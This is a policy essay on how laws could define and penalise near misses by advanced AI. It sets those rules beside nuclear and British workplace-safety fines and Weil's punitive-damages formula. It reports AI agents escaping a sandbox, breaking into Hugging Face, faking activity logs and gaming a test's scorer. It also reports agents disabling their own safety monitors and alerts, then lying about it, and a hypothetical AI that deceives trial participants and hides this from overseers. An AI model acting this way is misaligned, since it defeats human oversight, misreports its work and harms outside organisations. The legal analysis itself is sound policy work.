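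New York's original RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" more broadly than California's law does. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025), the term included any incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act replaced that test with California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

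### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

Nobody was physically injured and the losses were far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze each element of that category. They think the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might only have used every available means to finish the task. In their view, the evaluation exception arguably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. They consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited losses is far from mass injury.

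They wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their technical findings. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports METR's finding that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. But the agents focused mainly on the test's automated scorer, so a court would have to decide whether a grading tool is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

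The catastrophic-risk element is also arguable either way. The statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. Only scale is missing, and the word "demonstrates" leaves unclear how much scale an incident must show.

California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before METR's report came out, so he could not have learned of the faked logs from it. His conclusion is defensible, but the law's text does not require it.

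Some press accounts made SB 53 sound narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. The article also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

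Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential state channel for developers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The first summary will be anonymised. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but such contact is not an SB 53 filing.

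There is also no publicly known penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and no separate SB 53 claim appears in the accounts by CBS News and IBTimes UK.

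A closer fit for the deception category came in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, treating an instruction not to send chat messages as permission. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code and then told a programmer that it had not. This happened during ordinary work, not an evaluation, and the programmer was doing an internal job for OpenAI.

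A lawyer could still object that the agent removed the monitor before it lied, so the lie may have hidden the subversion without being the means of it. OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agent did anything dangerous while unmonitored. Whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk depends on what people think an unmonitored Astra might do, which is the same problem as with the bus.

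### Definitions outside the state laws

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers more kinds of harm, but it still requires that harm has occurred. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

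The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far above the American caps. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, from September 2025, addresses a separate duty for makers of high-risk systems.

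The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The definition carries no legal duties. It covers near misses, but also flaws that have not yet produced any event, which Wei and Heim separate from near misses.

In October 2026, three American agencies issued voluntary practices for companies that train and test the most advanced AI systems, which the agencies call "super intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the document defines an "SI control incident" as agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set on their task or measures that ensure human oversight. The definition does not require harm or proof of increased risk. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would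 require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute national security risk, but Congress has not passed it.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that before releasing a system, each developer write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the system cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident that the developer must report within 24 hours. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near misses or early warning signs.

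OpenAI made the other proposal in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

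### Harm, risk or a listed event

These definitions use three kinds of trigger, sometimes in combination. A harm trigger requires that someone or something has been harmed. A risk trigger requires showing that the danger of serious harm has grown or is greater than people thought. An event trigger requires only that a described event happened, regardless of the outcome.

A harm trigger is the easiest to apply, but by definition it excludes every near miss. Arnold and Llerena add that a report required only after mass injury would give a government little new information. A harm trigger can also cover events that reveal no large danger, as with the injured technician.

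A risk trigger describes what legislators care about, but the developer has to apply it first, within days and with an interest in concluding that the risk was small. Arnold and Llerena object that this requires knowledge only the report and a later investigation could supply. If the company judges the risk to be low, it files no report and nobody checks its judgment, but if it fears a penalty for misjudging the risk, it may report almost everything. A numerical threshold like those nuclear regulators use would help only if someone could calculate the probability.

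An event trigger, which defines a near miss by listing specific events, does not require anyone to estimate risk. But drafters have to think of the events in advance, so the definition will miss dangerous conduct they did not list. It will also cover trivial conduct that technically fits the description.

| Definition | Trigger | Does the July attack on Hugging Face qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, New York and Illinois: weights accessed or copied | Harm | No. Nobody suffered an injury. |
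| SB 53, New York and Illinois: harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm | No. Known losses fell far below the threshold. |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois: loss of control | Harm | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but without injury. |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois: deceiving the developer | Event and risk | Unclear. Deception is arguable, and increased catastrophic risk more doubtful. California's officials said the incident fell short. |
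| New York's original "safety incident" | Risk | Probably. "Demonstrable evidence" is open to dispute. |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Harm | Unclear. It depends on whether copying private data is serious harm to property, and on whether personal data was involved. |
| EU code of practice | Harm, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the duty reaches models that the developer has not released. |
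| OECD: "AI hazard" | Risk | The warnings of May and June fit. The attack did harm, so it fits the OECD's term "AI incident" better. |
| US agencies: "SI control incident" | Event | Yes. |
| Senate bill S. 5601 | Risk | Unclear. A break-in at a commercial site may not be an acute national security risk. |
| Ortega's proposal | Event, based on the developer's own claims | No as written, because it covers only released systems. Probably yes if extended to internal tests. |
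| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Event | Yes. The agents got past Hugging Face's security and copied private data. |

The clear positive answers all come from event triggers that are not yet binding. Only one of the American state laws is known to have been in force that July. Its trigger combines event and risk, and the answer under it is the most disputed.

### The case against vague triggers

A law that lets officials decide after an incident how much worse it could have been also gives them wide latitude over whom to pursue. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about California's lawsuit, although the suit does not use a near-miss statute. A spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over an industry-wide problem. According to IBTimes UK, the state's figure of more than 80 incidents came from information OpenAI gave the Attorney General's office. A rival that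 had looked less carefully for incidents would have given prosecutors less evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar objection in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), when it struck down part of a sentencing law that lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court held that this approach failed to give fair notice and invited arbitrary enforcement.

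The comparison has limits, because the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties than in criminal ones. A near-miss law that asked how dangerous a particular escape was would be less open to a vagueness challenge than the sentencing clause. It would be more open to one if a court had to imagine a different escape, with a different target or model, before imposing the penalty.

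Supporters of early penalties can answer the objection that "near miss" is too vague by tying penalties to specific events. The law could list three: someone or something takes a model's weights without permission, an agent disables its monitoring, or an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without authorisation. Investigators could settle most cases from server logs, without having to decide whether the incident might have gone on to harm a hospital, for example. Companies would also know in advance which failures could cost them money.

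Arnold and Llerena come close to this position. They think reporting laws should cover model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also include unexpected events and failures of safety or security that aren't on a fixed list, but would keep narrow categories for the more onerous duties. That division suits penalties too, because a false alarm does much more harm when it leads to a large fine than when it leads to a short report.

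### Would a list stay up to date?

The events of 2026 are a rough test of the three-item list. It would have covered the July attack, the intrusions by Anthropic's models and the October episode in which an agent removed its monitor. It would have excluded the May message board and the agents' takeover of the server that hosted it, because both happened inside OpenAI's own network.

Some cases would remain arguable. The September escape is one, because consulting a public chatbot does not clearly count as entering someone's system. OpenAI has also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times. Lawyers would dispute whether that is disabling a monitor or failing to start one.

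A fourth item, such as any agent gaining access that its operator had denied it, would cover the server takeover and probably the chatbot episode. It might also cover thousands of trivial events, such as an agent opening a file in the wrong folder. Drafters would then want to add a word like "significant", as the American agencies did in their definition, and people would again argue about how serious an event was. But those arguments would be narrower and would concern an event that did happen.

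Any trigger tied to the developer's own rules has a related weakness. If an incident is a breach of limits the operator set, an operator who sets few limits will have few incidents. A developer could likewise meet Ortega's requirement by making modest claims that are hard to weaken. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to assess less. A list would need to come with minimum requirements, such as that developers monitor agents during cybersecurity tests.

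Ortega's trigger has the advantage of updating with each release, since a developer would write a new safety argument for every system. Statutory lists change more slowly. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but this review does not include the list of critical safety incidents.

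Amending a statutory list could take a long time. If California's legislature took up agents' message boards in its 2027 session and the change took effect the following January, about 20 months would have passed since the first one appeared at OpenAI. New York's office must include any recommended amendments in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028. Arnold and Llerena would instead give an agency narrow authority to revise the list by regulation, including by dropping events that had become well understood. This would be faster but would give up some of the certainty that made a list attractive. Applying revisions only to later events would preserve fair notice, but a revision would always come too late to cover the first incident of a new kind.

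Even an up-to-date list determines only whether an event qualifies as a near miss. A regulator who wanted the fine to reflect the danger would still have to estimate how bad the event could have been.

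## How regulators price an accident that did not happen

For decades, regulators outside AI have estimated what a near miss could have led to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates the chance that a fault or mishap would have wrecked a reactor. When British courts sentence employers for exposing people to danger, they grade the harm that might have followed without calculating a probability. Either approach can lead to a fine even when nobody was hurt.

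### Calculating the chance of a reactor accident

The NRC measures danger by the likelihood of core damage, an accident in which the fuel at the centre of a reactor overheats and starts to break down. A plant's core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per year of operation. The anti-nuclear group NIRS quotes NRC staff as putting this frequency at 0.000066 for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, or about one accident in 15,000 years.

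Core damage is too rare for engineers to observe its frequency directly, so they calculate it from the frequencies of smaller failures. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree takes one of those systems and lists the combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies that would stop it. Components fail often enough across the industry for engineers to estimate their failure rates. Multiplying the rates along one branch gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding up the sequences that end in core damage gives the total.

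When inspectors find that a nuclear plant has neglected something, the NRC gives the finding a colour based on how much the neglect raised the risk. A second NRC scheme, started in 1979, looks for precursors, which are events or conditions that would have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds for both schemes.

| Added chance of core damage | Colour of an inspection finding | Precursor programme |
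|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Green | Not a precursor |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Red | Significant precursor |

The two schemes measure slightly different things, a distinction the NRC (2000) drew in its inspection manual. In the blasting contractor's case, the colour scale would measure how much a year of skipped safety checks raised the yearly chance of hitting somebody. For a sudden event, the precursor programme would estimate how likely a disaster was once a particular rock was in the air.

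The method also determines which hypothetical circumstances to count. Analysts keep the failures that occurred and assume that everything else would have failed at its usual rate. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply, shut down automatically and switched to its emergency generators, as designed. The NRC still calculated a 4 in a million chance of core damage, because the generators might have failed. Two months earlier, an operator at the Watts Bar plant had closed the wrong valve while the duplicate cooling system was off for maintenance, leaving neither system available. Staff reopened the valve four minutes later. The NRC rated the mistake Green because it lasted so briefly, although it looks worse than a power cut.

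Both cases come from the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Plants sent the NRC 165 event reports that year. Staff screened out 141, analysed 24 and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. The NRC counted 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total calculated risk. A penalty scheme that treated all 74 alike would have directed most of its effort at events that each added little risk.

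### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks in the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid, probably for six to eight years. Only the lid's stainless steel lining still held in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. According to NIRS, the lining was three-sixteenths of an inch thick and was bulging under a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

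The lining held and no radioactive material escaped, so this was a near miss. Later that year the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, found two more faults. In an accident, debris could have blocked the sump that collects spilled cooling water for reuse, and it could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) shows how the agency quantified this. The most dangerous sequence began with the lid bursting and causing a large leak. Analysts normally put the chance of a large leak at about 5 in a million a year. To estimate it for a lid in this condition, they asked experts how big the hole might have been a year before its discovery and how fast it was growing. They then simulated many possible holes and found that about 3 in 100 would have burst.

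After a large leak, the plant would have needed the sump. Analysts estimated a 20 percent chance that the sump would fail and an 80 percent chance that operators would not recover from the failure. Multiplying these by the 3 percent chance of a large leak gives 0.0048, or roughly 5 in 1,000. Smaller leaks and other sequences brought the total to 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

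Only four of the 18 events the NRC had rated significant since 1979 were worse than the near miss at Davis-Besse, according to an NRC notice (2004). One was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and another was an earlier failure at the same plant as the near miss. The agency stressed that its risk figure covers damage to the core and does not estimate the chance of a radioactive release, which the concrete containment building might have prevented. The NRC therefore never had to estimate how many people might have died.

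The figure of 6 in 1,000 was a best estimate. When analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000, though they did not calculate a full distribution of the uncertainty. Even the lowest of these figures was above the threshold for a significant precursor.

### What the penalties punished

The colour scale usually leads to more inspections and seldom to a fine. Under the enforcement policy that applied to Davis-Besse, the NRC did not normally consider a fine for a colour-rated finding unless it had actual consequences. Red findings were an exception and could lead to a fine up to the legal maximum. The NRC gave the corroded lid alone a Red rating, and in April 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history.

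The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), the letter that announced the fine, explains how the agency set it. FirstEnergy had restarted the reactor in May 2000 without fully cleaning or inspecting the lid and had run it until February 2002. The legal maximum was $110,000 a day, rising to $120,000 in November 2000, for a total of about $75 million. The NRC chose $5 million for that violation, a fifteenth of the maximum. It considered how serious the danger was, how many chances the company had missed to find the leak and how much it had earned by running the plant. It also considered that the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal. The letter gives no formula linking the $5 million to any probability.

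The NRC did not need a probability to prove the violation, because the plant's operating rules banned running the reactor with any leak through the vessel or its fittings. A similar rule, triggered by an event, would suit AI escapes. In the plant's case, the risk estimate made a fine possible and helped to justify its size.

The remaining $450,000 covered four wilful violations. For each of these, the NRC set a severity level with a fixed base amount, then considered whether the company deserved credit for finding the problem itself and for fixing it. It gave credit for neither, which would have doubled each base amount if the law had not capped the penalties.

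The criminal case followed in January 2006, when the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) announced an agreement to defer prosecution. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that the company could not pass either payment on to its electricity customers.

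| Payment | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| NRC fine, 2005 | $5 million | Running the reactor with a leak |
| NRC fine, 2005 | $220,000 | Wilfully neglecting cleaning and follow-up |
| NRC fine, 2005 | $230,000 | Wilfully inaccurate or incomplete information |
| Agreement with the Department of Justice, 2006 | $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects | False statements to the NRC |

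FirstEnergy paid about $5.2 million for the danger and more than five times as much for misleading the regulator. Individuals faced consequences only for what they had said or written. The NRC banned Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, from the industry for five years over his records of the cleaning. A grand jury indicted two employees and a contractor for false statements. David Geisen, one of the employees, received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Geisen* (Gibbons, 2010) and Siemaszko's in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010).

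The danger and the deceit are harder to separate than the table suggests, because the deceit prolonged the danger. In 2001 the NRC told plants to check for this kind of cracking by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, supported the request with inaccurate information and got until February 16, 2002. The NRC's executive director said in the agency's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) that the NRC would have shut the plant immediately had it known about the leak.

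Prosecutors could prove a false statement from documents, without asking a jury to imagine the reactor bursting. California's SB 53 likewise punishes misleading reports but not the loss of control itself. The NRC, by contrast, could also fine FirstEnergy for the leak.

### British offences of exposing people to risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 goes further than the NRC's usual practice, because it makes creating a risk a crime even if no one is hurt. Section 2 requires employers to protect their workers, and section 3 requires them to run their business without exposing other people to health or safety risks. Both duties apply so far as is reasonably practicable, and breaching either is an offence.

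The Court of Appeal settled what "risk" means in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors had found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in a cooling tower at the London museum. There was no evidence that anyone had caught the disease. The court held that the possibility of danger was enough, rejecting the museum's argument that the prosecution had to prove bacteria had escaped to where the public could inhale them. On that reading, the contractor has already committed a crime when the rock lands on the empty road, if it could reasonably have prevented this.

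*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a worker who died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the prosecution only has to prove that the employer exposed people to a risk. It need not identify each thing the employer did wrong. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Lord Hope added in the leading judgment that the law is concerned with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones.

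This division of the burden of proof would matter a great deal for AI, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under a similar law, a regulator would only have to show that an escape had put people at risk. OpenAI would then have to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to switch on a monitoring system it already owned.

When a company is convicted of a health and safety offence in England and Wales, the judge sets the fine using a Sentencing Council guideline that took effect in February 2016. The guideline treats the offence as the creation of a risk, whether or not anyone was harmed. The judge starts by assessing how bad the harm could have been and how likely it was, and uses the answers to choose a harm category.

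| Worst harm risked | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, lifelong dependence on care or a much shorter life | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Lasting disability or irreversible illness | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Anything less serious | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 |

The guideline puts no numbers on "high", "medium" and "low". The judge then decides how culpable the company was. Culpability is low if the company came close to the proper standard, and very high if it broke the law deliberately or flagrantly disregarded it. These are the 2016 starting points for companies with a turnover of £50 million or more.

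| Culpability | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

Suppose the blasting contractor has a turnover of £60 million, has skipped its safety checks for months despite complaints from its own staff, and throws a rock onto an empty road. The rock could have killed someone, so the judge uses the top row of the first table. If the judge thinks the likelihood of that harm was medium, the offence falls into category 2. Ignoring complaints points to high culpability, so the fine starts at £1.1 million, within a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million.

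The rock could have hit a bus full of people, and when an offence endangers several people, the judge must consider moving up a category or well up the range. The judge might go to £1.6 million, then take off £100,000 because the contractor has a clean record and has since fixed the problem. After checking that the sum is proportionate to the contractor's finances, the judge would take off a third for an early guilty plea, leaving a fine of £1 million even though the rock hit nothing.

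A broken windscreen would not change this, because under the guideline a court should not move up a category for actual harm less serious than the harm risked. A death would probably raise the fine, so luck still matters, but much less than in a lawsuit, where the contractor would owe nothing because the road was empty.

The judge's view of likelihood matters more. The starting point would have been £540,000 if the judge had called the likelihood low and £2.4 million, about four and a half times as much, if the judge had called it high. Culpability has a larger effect. Within category 2, the starting point for the most culpable companies is twenty times that for the least culpable. The British scheme therefore depends more on how carelessly the company behaved, which a court can usually establish from the company's records, than on what might have happened.

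### What an AI regulator could use now

An AI regulator in 2026 has far less information and enforcement power than the NRC. California's emergency services office receives reports on only a narrow class of incidents, and the EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines only since August. The UK's AI Security Institute can describe what models are capable of but cannot fine anyone. The best evidence about near misses is in the developers' own logs, and outsiders have seen samples at the developers' invitation.

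Those logs can yield some rates. Anthropic's three intrusions in 141,006 test runs come to about one in 47,000. That rate is the starting point of an event tree, like the rate at which pipes break, but it comes from one company's tests, which had a particular mistake in their set-up. Nobody has measured the later branches: how often an escaped agent reaches something like a hospital network, how often it then does damage, and how often somebody stops it in time.

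Some of these gaps will shrink as incidents accumulate, but others come from differences between reactors and AI systems. Core damage is a single physical state, and engineers agree on what it is. AI catastrophes could take many forms, including an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, and each would need its own tree. A reactor changes slowly over decades of operation, whereas developers replace their leading models within months, so one model's failure rates may be of little use in estimating the next model's.

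Fault trees also depend on knowing how components fail. Unlike a pump, OpenAI's agents looked for ways round their restrictions, and they did so together. Safeguards that look independent on a diagram might all fail at once against agents that share what they learn, so multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates could understate the danger. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem, called common-cause failure, but they can estimate it from decades of records of such failures.

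Computed estimates may still become possible. Ortega cites a 1975 NRC study that put the worst reactor accident at up to 3,000 early deaths and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. The precursor programme began four years later, and analysts have been improving its models since. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to drive similar work on AI if developers have to buy cover, as nuclear operators do. With so few losses on record, insurers would have to model how a disaster might happen. That work would take years and would start only once cover was mandatory.

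A regulator could use graded judgement today. Ortega's proposed trigger already works this way, because a regulator can decide whether an event has weakened a developer's safety claim without estimating a probability. After such an event, he would let a government agency examine the system and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. The NRC usually responds to a bad colour rating in a similar way, by increasing inspections without imposing a financial penalty.

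A regulator could adapt the British tables to set a fine. The Hugging Face attack can serve as an example, leaving aside that the 1974 Act protects people's health and safety, not their data. OpenAI's record on culpability looks poor, because the British guideline counts ignored concerns and a failure to change after earlier incidents towards high culpability, and the company had both the June alarm and the July server crash to learn from. OpenAI could answer that its managers had not understood what the crash revealed, which might lower its culpability to medium.

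The harm risked is harder to classify. A prosecutor might say that agents able to run code on Hugging Face's servers could have caused deaths, though with a low likelihood, which gives category 3. OpenAI would say that the realistic worst case was more stolen data, which gives category 4. With high culpability, the starting points are £540,000 for category 3 and £240,000 for category 4, a little more than a factor of two apart.

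The regulator could narrow the dispute further by counting the barriers that failed. The NRC did this alongside the calculation in its 2004 account of Davis-Besse, noting that the damaged vessel was one of three barriers against a radioactive release and that the other two, the fuel's metal casing and the containment building, were unaffected. For an escaped AI agent, the barriers might be the sandbox, the developer's monitoring and the target's defences. In July the sandbox failed, the most useful monitoring was off and Hugging Face's defences failed in part before its staff noticed the intrusion. Investigators could establish this from logs and interviews, without estimating how an attack on a hospital would have gone.

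### The danger of false precision

Critics of computed penalties worry that a guessed number would look like a measurement. Suppose a regulator estimates that an escaped agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a system that lives depend on, a 1 in 100 chance of then doing catastrophic damage, and a 1 in 10 chance of doing it before anyone intervenes. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 million, and the regulator might set the fine at that amount.

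Each of the three inputs is a guess that could easily be ten times too high or too low. The expected harm could therefore be anywhere from $10,000, if all three are too high, to $10 billion, if all three are too low. These are the extremes, since errors would often partly cancel. Even so, a company's expert and a regulator's expert could both defend their assumptions and reach sums a thousand times apart, and the fine would depend on which of them the judge believed. The company would have an advantage, since it holds the data and can afford more experts.

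Nuclear power shows that the problem remains even with good models. Before anyone had looked at the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, NRC staff estimated the added risk at between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 8,000 a year, according to figures quoted by NIRS. The later estimate of 6 in 1,000 was about 46 times the top of that range. Part of the gap arose because the later figure included the faulty sump and pumps, but the main reason was that nobody had imagined a hole in the lid, so no model included one. AI regulators should expect many surprises of this kind.

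If the NRC had set the fine in strict proportion to risk, with $5 million corresponding to its best estimate, its own range of assumptions would have allowed any amount from about $1.7 million to $25 million. The NRC used the estimate only to place the event in a broad risk band, then set the amount by judgement. Each band covers a tenfold range of risk, so a large error in the estimate may not change the rating. Near the edge of a band, though, a small change in an assumption can move a company from Yellow to Red. An NRC paper outlines a way to rate inspection findings by qualitative measures instead, but describes the method as conceptual.

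Defenders of calculation fairly reply that grades hide the guesswork without removing it. A judge who calls a likelihood "medium" has also estimated a probability, but without showing how. When the NRC published its assumptions about the sump, FirstEnergy could challenge each of them, whereas a contractor who thinks that "medium" should have been "low" has far fewer specifics to dispute. Grades can also combine very different risks. A 1 in 200 chance of killing someone and a 1 in 200,000 chance might both count as low, though the first is a thousand times higher.

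For AI in 2026, the case for grades is stronger, mainly because the errors in a calculation would be so large. A calculation is worth contesting when its inputs rest on data, as most of the NRC's do, but otherwise it only looks rigorous and leads to an expensive argument between experts. Regulators could still ask developers to publish rough event trees with ranges after each incident, with no fine attached, so that later estimates have something to build on.

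Grades borrowed from Britain would have a serious gap, however, because the top row of the harm table starts at a single death and covers both a rock that might hit a bus and an event that might kill a million people. The judge can allow for the number of people endangered, but the highest range in the guideline ends at £10 million. A court may go beyond that for a very large company, but the guideline does not say how far. A legislature that wanted fines to reflect catastrophic risk would have to add rows to the table and choose the amounts itself. Under Weil's proposal for extra damages, a court would instead put a monetary value on the unrealised harm without using a table.

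## Extra damages when a small harm reveals a large risk

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for harm done by their advanced AI systems. If the harm was small enough for the company to pay for, but the way it happened suggested that the same system could have caused a catastrophe, the jury in an ordinary lawsuit would estimate the unrealised harm and add punitive damages for that risk.

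He would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, and would direct part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. A notice from Harvard (2026) shows that he was still presenting strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance as one package in February 2026.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

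Suppose 100 participants have each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil calls cases like this near misses. People were hurt, though, so the trial is a lesser incident, and the proposal depends on that.

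### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general rule:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one claimant.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged at the time the company trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the company could pay for.
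- EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to this claimant's injury.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

The last two are elasticities. If a precaution that halves the claimant's expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. In the clinical trial, all participants were deceived in the same way, so EP equals EA and the last fraction drops out. Each claimant's share of the payable harm is 1/100, and 1/100 of $2 billion is $20 million.

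Now suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants and injured the other 50 by misreading a dosage table. Better safeguards against deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than better table reading. If the elasticities are 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and the deceived participants would receive about $33.3 million each and the others about $6.7 million each.

The total is still $2 billion, because the formula compares each injury only with the average. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.01, the participants would again receive $20 million each, although preventing their injuries would barely affect the catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he says in a comment that extra damages should be available only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also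 reduce the large risk. He says it is really important to give the elasticity heavy weight, because companies might otherwise eliminate only the small harms.

How much this matters depends on how well juries can estimate N. If they can do so accurately, a company that makes its system safer will owe less, even if small harms don't become less common. If juries reach roughly the same figure in every case, a company can reduce its expected damages only by having fewer small accidents. That lowers the risk of a catastrophe only when the two are closely linked. Including the elasticities in the formula would therefore matter most when juries estimate the risk poorly.

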